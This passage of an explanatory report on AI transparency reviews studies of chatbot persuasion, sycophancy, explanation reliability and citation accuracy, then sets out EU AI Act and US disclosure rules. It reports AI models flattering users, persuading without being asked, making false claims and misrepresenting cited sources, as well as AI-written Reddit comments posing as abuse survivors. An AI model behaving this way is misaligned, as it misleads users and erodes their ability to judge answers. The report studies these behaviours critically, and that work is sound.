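A smaller shift also doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test whether people became better at telling the campaign's true claims from its false ones. Someone who discounts everything a persuasive chatbot says will avoid some errors but miss some facts. A disclosure like this protects people only if the campaign describes its instructions honestly.

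More general warnings have had less effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

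Both warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning reliably made people less convinced they had been in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI but not how much it influences them.

The warnings clearly changed how people felt about the chatbot somewhat, and they may also have slightly changed how people judged themselves. People's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than some of the drops in trust. These falls were not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the results also didn't rule out reductions larger than 0.15, the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

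### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Disclosing the instructions a campaign gave a chatbot doesn't help when nobody told it to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in chatbots' answers to ordinary requests for advice and information. They took 40 questions from Reddit forums about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects. In 6,000 simulated conversations, one model played the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional, and five other models answered, both with and without an instruction to persuade.

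Without that instruction, 7,654 of 7,657 model replies contained at least one technique from a list of 40. The most common was an appeal to logic, in 68.9% of replies. Of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts, 63.4% contained a technique and 22.6% appealed to logic. People relied more than the models did on negative emotion and personal testimony. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of the models' replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall.

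The simulations had no human users, so these figures don't show that chatbots change people's minds in nearly every conversation. The list of persuasive techniques also includes logic and evidence, which are hard to avoid when explaining anything. A model did the classifying, and the two human experts who prepared its test examples agreed only moderately on rarer techniques.

When the researchers told the models to persuade, the share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points to 3.7%. Users might notice a threat or a sales pitch, but they are less likely to notice that a chatbot has stopped encouraging them to reflect.

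From November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich tested undisclosed AI persuasion on real people by posting more than a thousand AI-written comments on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum without telling its users or moderators. Some accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, they first used another model to infer the original poster's age, gender and politics from that person's earlier posts.

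The researchers told the moderators about the experiment, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The moderators objected that the forum's users had never agreed to take part and that its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers argued that the test would be realistic only if people didn't know about it, but they decided not to publish. The university said it would review such studies more strictly.

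According to a draft of the results, the AI comments changed people's minds at three to six times the usual human rate. Without a published paper, that figure deserves little weight. The experiment also had no group that knew the comments came from an AI, so it couldn't show how much the concealment contributed. But a label would have mattered even if the arguments had stayed just as persuasive. A story about surviving abuse is evidence only if the speaker lived through it, and readers who knew the speaker was a program would have known the story was false.

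### Explanations and expressed doubt

An explanation should help people judge an answer if its quality reveals whether the answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people and the models GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Users don't normally see those probabilities.

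One measure was calibration error, which shows how far confidence is from accuracy. The researchers grouped answers into bands by confidence and calculated:

calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band × gap between average confidence and share correct)

Calibration error is the average gap between how confident people are in answers and how often those answers are right. If people are 90% confident in half the answers but only 60% of those are right, and 60% confident in the rest but only 50% of those are right, the error is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10, or 20 points. People's calibration error was much larger than the models'. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people trusted the answers too much.

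The other measure was how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, but the confidence of people reading the explanations scored only 59% or 60%. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were wrong.

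In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The phrase "I am not sure" lowered their confidence.

An AI's expressions of doubt are useful only if they appear when the model is likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed the ratings, keeping only those where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at distinguishing right from wrong answers. This was a simulation with older models, so it shows what well-matched wording could achieve rather than how current chatbots behave.

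*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people followed an AI's wrong answers. The researchers gave 308 Americans eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta that was right half the time. They chose questions that most people got wrong without help, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

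| What came with Theta's answer | People who answered correctly when Theta was right | People who answered correctly when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| An explanation and source links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more whether it was right or wrong. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. In one contradictory case, Theta answered "yes" to the Brazil question and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three explanations were contradictory, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions.

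In interviews before the experiment, nine of 16 participants treated ChatGPT's explanations as at least partly an account of how it had reached its answers. The tests of faithfulness are a good reason not to assume this.

### Source links

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, source links were the only addition to the answers of Theta, the AI system, that helped people both when it was right and when it was wrong. Even with links, more than two-thirds of people gave the wrong answer when Theta did. Whether to add an explanation as well depends on how accurate the system is. At Theta's 50% accuracy, people would get slightly more answers right with links alone than with links and an explanation. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would get about 74% right with links and an explanation, and 69% with links alone.

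Links can help people check an answer only if they open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't open any. People who check sources may already be more careful, so opening the link may not explain the whole difference. In another user study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people checked ChatGPT's references more often than those of the other systems tested, but clicked on only about 12% of them. They were still satisfied with the answers, including those from systems with less accurate references.

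Kim and colleagues used real, relevant and mostly accurate sources, which users of actual chatbots can't count on. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from online expert communities, then compared 761,495 citations with the pages they pointed to. In 30.6% of cases the model's sentence did not faithfully reflect the page, and in 27.1% the page was an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

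Choosing unsuitable sources and misrepresenting sources were often problems for different models. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable source only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. A Claude Haiku model chose unsuitable sources more often (30.1%) but misrepresented its sources less often (12.3%). Another model did the grading, though its grades agreed well with people's on samples. The researchers could retrieve only 63% of the original citations.

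Invented sources are less common. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) puts them at 1% to 2% of citations in chatbots' web searches, while *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses it tested were invented. Software can catch many invented sources by testing whether their addresses work. Catching a real page that doesn't support the claim takes more effort, because someone has to read the page and compare it with the claim.

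Designers have little evidence on how to encourage people to do that. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) states that the best way to present sources is unclear. The experiments with good links also don't show whether bad links do harm. Researchers could test this by linking the same wrong answer to a page that contradicts it, a page that repeats the error, or an irrelevant page from a respected institution. If people who never opened the link trusted all three versions more than the same answer without a link, they would be treating the link as a sign of reliability, whatever the page contained.

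## What transparency does the law require, and what does it leave out?

The European Union's AI Act requires different disclosures to different people. A voter learns that she is chatting with a machine, a hospital learns how accurate its triage software is, and a regulator can ask how a company tested its model. The Act also bans some forms of manipulation, but a ban doesn't by itself help anyone notice manipulation.

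Under the Act, a provider is a company that offers an AI system under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a law firm that drafts letters with it is a deployer. Someone who uses ChatGPT for private purposes is neither.

EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that score loan applicants or sort emergency patients. They explain in the recitals to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready in time. An independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts the delay at 16 months for systems that the Act lists by use and 12 months for those in regulated products, which moves the deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028. Orrick's *EU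 AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same years.

| What the duty concerns | Article | Who receives the information | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a person is dealing with AI, or with content made by AI | 50 | Users, readers and viewers | Applies |
| How a company built and tested a general-purpose model | 53 and 55 | Mostly regulators and other companies | Applies |
| How well a high-risk system works | 13 | The organisation using it | Postponed |
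| Why an organisation made a decision about someone | 86 | The person affected | Unclear until the high-risk rules apply |
| Whether a system manipulates people | 5 | Nobody automatically | Ban applies |

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Under the amended law, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the notice must appear from the start of the first interaction. A system that works only in the background doesn't need one.

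Providers must also put machine-readable marks in the text, images, sound and video that their systems generate, so that software can detect where it came from. The rule exempts some output, such as source code. Systems on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) notes. In August, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had described how it would mark Claude's text.

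Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear without special tools. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. This text needs no label if an editor or someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A spell-check doesn't count as review. For example, a newspaper can print an AI-written article about a hospital closure without a label if an editor has checked the facts and the paper takes editorial responsibility for it.

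The Commission counts scientific developments among matters of public interest. A company that published an AI-written proof in Europe without expert review might therefore have to label it. Readers would learn from the label that a machine wrote the proof, but not how the machine found it or whether it is correct.

National authorities handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Labels did not make AI less persuasive in the larger experiments, so Article 50 is better suited to preventing impersonation than to reducing AI's persuasiveness.

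### How companies built and tested their models

Article 53 covers general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 53* shows that three audiences receive different amounts of information:

- Regulators can request technical documentation on how the provider trained, tested and evaluated the model.
- Companies that build products on the model receive enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, subject to protection for trade secrets.
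- The public receives a summary of the content used for training.

The public summary might show that a model was trained on medical websites, but not how often it gives wrong advice about antibiotics. A provider that releases its model's weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the documentation for regulators and other companies, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

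The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold now under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires providers to test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft or attack, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office must keep the information it receives confidential, so a regulator may know a good deal about a model that its users do not.

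These duties apply to discoveries only indirectly. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act does not cover research and development on a model before the company places it on the market. The model that produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was unreleased, so this exclusion probably applied to the search for the proof. Even for a released model, Article 53 requires general documentation of the model, not a record of how it reached a particular theorem.

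Companies vary widely in what they publish voluntarily. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the sources of their training data, the computing power they used and how people use the model. The average score was 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

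Because the criteria changed in 2025, the gap between 95 and 14 within that edition is more informative than a drop from an earlier edition, such as Meta's. The gap suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice, since IBM was able to publish information that other companies withheld, although it may also have had less to lose commercially. The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could earn points by reporting poor test results.

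### Why an organisation made a decision

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the instructions must include the software's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of patients. A nurse who reads that the software is less reliable for small children could then rely on her own judgement when a toddler arrives.

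Providers must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so the Act does not require them to use a model whose workings people can follow. The hospital receives the instructions, but the patient has no right to them under this article.

The patient may be able to use Article 86 instead. It applies when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't cover systems that help run critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

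A bank that refuses a loan might explain that software gave the applicant a low score, mainly because of her short credit history, and that an employee confirmed the refusal. She could then correct a mistake in her credit record. But the bank needs to know that her credit history actually lowered the score. If it asked a language model to explain its own output, the answer could be as incomplete as the models' stated reasoning in the hint tests. Article 86 doesn't specify how to establish that an explanation is true.

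People may also be unable to use this right until December 2027, because it applies only to systems that count as high-risk, and lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules.

### Manipulation

Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A system breaks this rule only if several further conditions hold:

1. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
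2. It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
3. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that sells supplements by falsely telling diabetics that the authorities have recalled their insulin would probably meet all of these conditions. A chatbot that uses 37 claims, a quarter of them false, to persuade someone to support rent controls is a much harder case. Making many claims is not obviously a manipulative technique, the falsehoods may be accidental, and changing someone's opinion about rents may not harm anyone.

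The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* argues that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate people. This matters for chatbots because training that rewards persuasive replies could produce deceptive ones without an engineer asking for them. Enforcement still depends on someone noticing the deception. The ban took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Forum found in a companion article that no authority had announced any action under Article 5.

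The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, addresses manipulation before a model reaches the public. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to always assess four systemic risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers persuasion, deception or personal targeting that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

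A signatory has to work out how its model could cause such harm, test the model, decide what level of risk is acceptable and give the AI Office a report before release. Based on the persuasion experiments, a useful test might measure things such as how far a model shifts opinions and how many of its claims are false. But the Code requires companies to define their own risk levels, so two companies could get similar results and reach different decisions.

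Testing before release can also miss what happens afterwards. Uuk reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories their monitoring can include analysing how people use a model. The Office and signatories also discussed clauses that let a company consider releasing a riskier model if competitors do so first. The Office said companies could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence.

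OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025. It had tracked persuasion as one of the framework's four categories of serious risk since 2023, and in 2024 it rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit the framework's revised criteria for severe harms, and that it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

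A framework designed to stop catastrophes may be poorly suited to a harm that consists of many small shifts in opinion, and usage rules can address campaigning directly. But outsiders can't learn from those rules how persuasive a new model is. By signing the EU Code a few months later, OpenAI committed to assessing harmful manipulation for the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary of the results.

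### What US law requires

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks and, for each new model, a report that summarises their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

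Unlike the EU's rules for models on the market, the California law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use to the state. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons or cyberattacks. An unreleased model's correct but unreadable proof would not meet this definition.

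New York's RAISE Act, which will take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to California's law. It also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident to the state.

On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it also provides for an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor could check a company's claims about its tests, which readers of a published framework can't do. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

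| Measure | What developers disclose or agree to | Who learns about it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents, risks from internal use | The public for the first two, the state for the others | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework, serious incidents | The public for the first, the state for the second | January 2027 |
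| White House accord | Internal controls and an external audit | At least the auditor and the company's board | Signed September 2026, not enforceable |

All three measures address how companies manage risk, and none gives users a way to check whether a particular answer is true.

### A voter and a false claim

Suppose that in December 2026 a political party in an EU country runs a chatbot built on a commercial model. A voter asks it about healthcare, and it tells her that a rival candidate voted to close the local hospital. The candidate actually voted to keep it open. The voter believes the chatbot and changes her vote.

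Article 50 ensures she knows she is talking to AI. If she copies the reply into an email, a machine-readable mark may help someone identify it as AI-generated. The duty to label text on matters of public interest probably doesn't apply, because a private conversation isn't a publication. Article 50 doesn't require the party to reveal the chatbot's instructions, although in one experiment revealing them roughly halved the shift in people's opinions. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to name their sponsor, but it is unclear whether a chatbot's replies count.

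The model's developer may have tested it for harmful manipulation under Article 55. The AI Office could learn from the tests that the model often makes false claims when asked to persuade people, but it wouldn't learn about this conversation. Article 86 doesn't apply, because it covers decisions that a deployer makes about a person, and here the voter made the decision herself.

Article 5 might make the chatbot illegal if the party designed it to deceive. An authority would have to show that the deception impaired her ability to decide, changed her vote and was likely to cause significant harm. The last condition is hard to apply to a single vote, but it would be easier to apply if the chatbot misled thousands of people. If the model got the voting record wrong by mistake, the case would be even weaker.

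The voter can complain to a national authority if she has grounds to think someone has broken the Act, as Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* explains. But she believes the chatbot, so she has no reason to complain.

Her position would improve a little once the high-risk rules apply. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence how people vote, so the party's chatbot would have to keep automatic logs, and a regulator could ask the provider for any logs it controls. The logs must record events that help identify risks, but not necessarily the full text of every conversation. A general-purpose chatbot that made the same mistake while answering an ordinary question would fall outside this category, because its provider didn't intend it to influence votes.

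None of these duties would reliably reveal the false claim, because someone would have to compare it with the candidate's voting record. Lawmakers could make this check more likely by requiring parties to keep their chatbots' conversations and let independent fact-checkers examine a sample with the voters' names removed. This would not require anyone to understand the model, though it would need strict privacy rules.

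### Should the law require models that people can understand?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones after the fact. An explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, she argued, because if it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, people who rely on it will be misled in the other 10%.

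Rudin also rejected the assumption that opaque models are generally more accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin and her colleagues developed a method that produced a short list of rules that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, using only age, sex and number of previous offences. A defendant could check those three facts and see how each affected the result. With a secret formula, a typing error in the data might go unnoticed.

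In the same year, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should put tested accuracy before explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use these drugs because they could observe the results. But plausible theories have often led doctors to favour treatments that turned out not to work. In London's view, patients could die if doctors reject a more accurate diagnostic system because nobody can explain it.

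A 2015 study of pneumonia by Rich Caruana and colleagues supports both arguments. It described models that predicted which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One readable model had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, but this was because hospitals gave them more intensive care, so sending them home would have been dangerous. Researchers caught the problem because they could read the rule, and they worried that a more accurate neural network had learned the same rule in a form they couldn't read.

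That supports Rudin, but London could reply that the models were accurate only at predicting deaths under existing care. Nobody had tested whether patients did better when hospitals used the predictions to decide whom to admit. A trial of that use might have exposed the danger, though possibly only after harming some patients. A readable model let researchers find the mistake before running such a trial.

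The choice also depends on how much less accurate an interpretable model is and how many of its mistakes people can correct. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loan decisions. An opaque model that is 91% accurate makes 900 mistakes, and an interpretable one that is 90% accurate makes 1,000. The interpretable model gives better results if reading its rules lets applicants and staff correct more than 100 additional mistakes without overturning correct decisions. If the opaque model were 97% accurate, they would have to correct more than 700.

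Rudin's case is strongest for decisions like these, where the data consist of a few meaningful facts and the person affected may want to challenge the outcome. It would be reasonable to require an organisation to show that its opaque model is substantially more accurate than a readable one before using it to refuse loans or parole, and Rudin proposed something close to this. For reading scans or conversing in ordinary language, the best readable models may be much worse or not exist, so a rule that permitted only readable models would effectively ban AI from those tasks.

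London's standard is more practical there, but it requires more than a good average score. The hospital's triage software would need testing on the kinds of patients the hospital treats and for the decisions nurses will base on it, and again when the provider changes the model. A company can do this for a narrow medical tool, but it is much harder for a general chatbot, because one user might ask about amoxicillin and the next about an election.

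The AI Act is closer to London's position than to Rudin's. Article 13 requires providers to report tested accuracy but allows opaque models. Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation but doesn't require a model that makes the explanation easy to verify.
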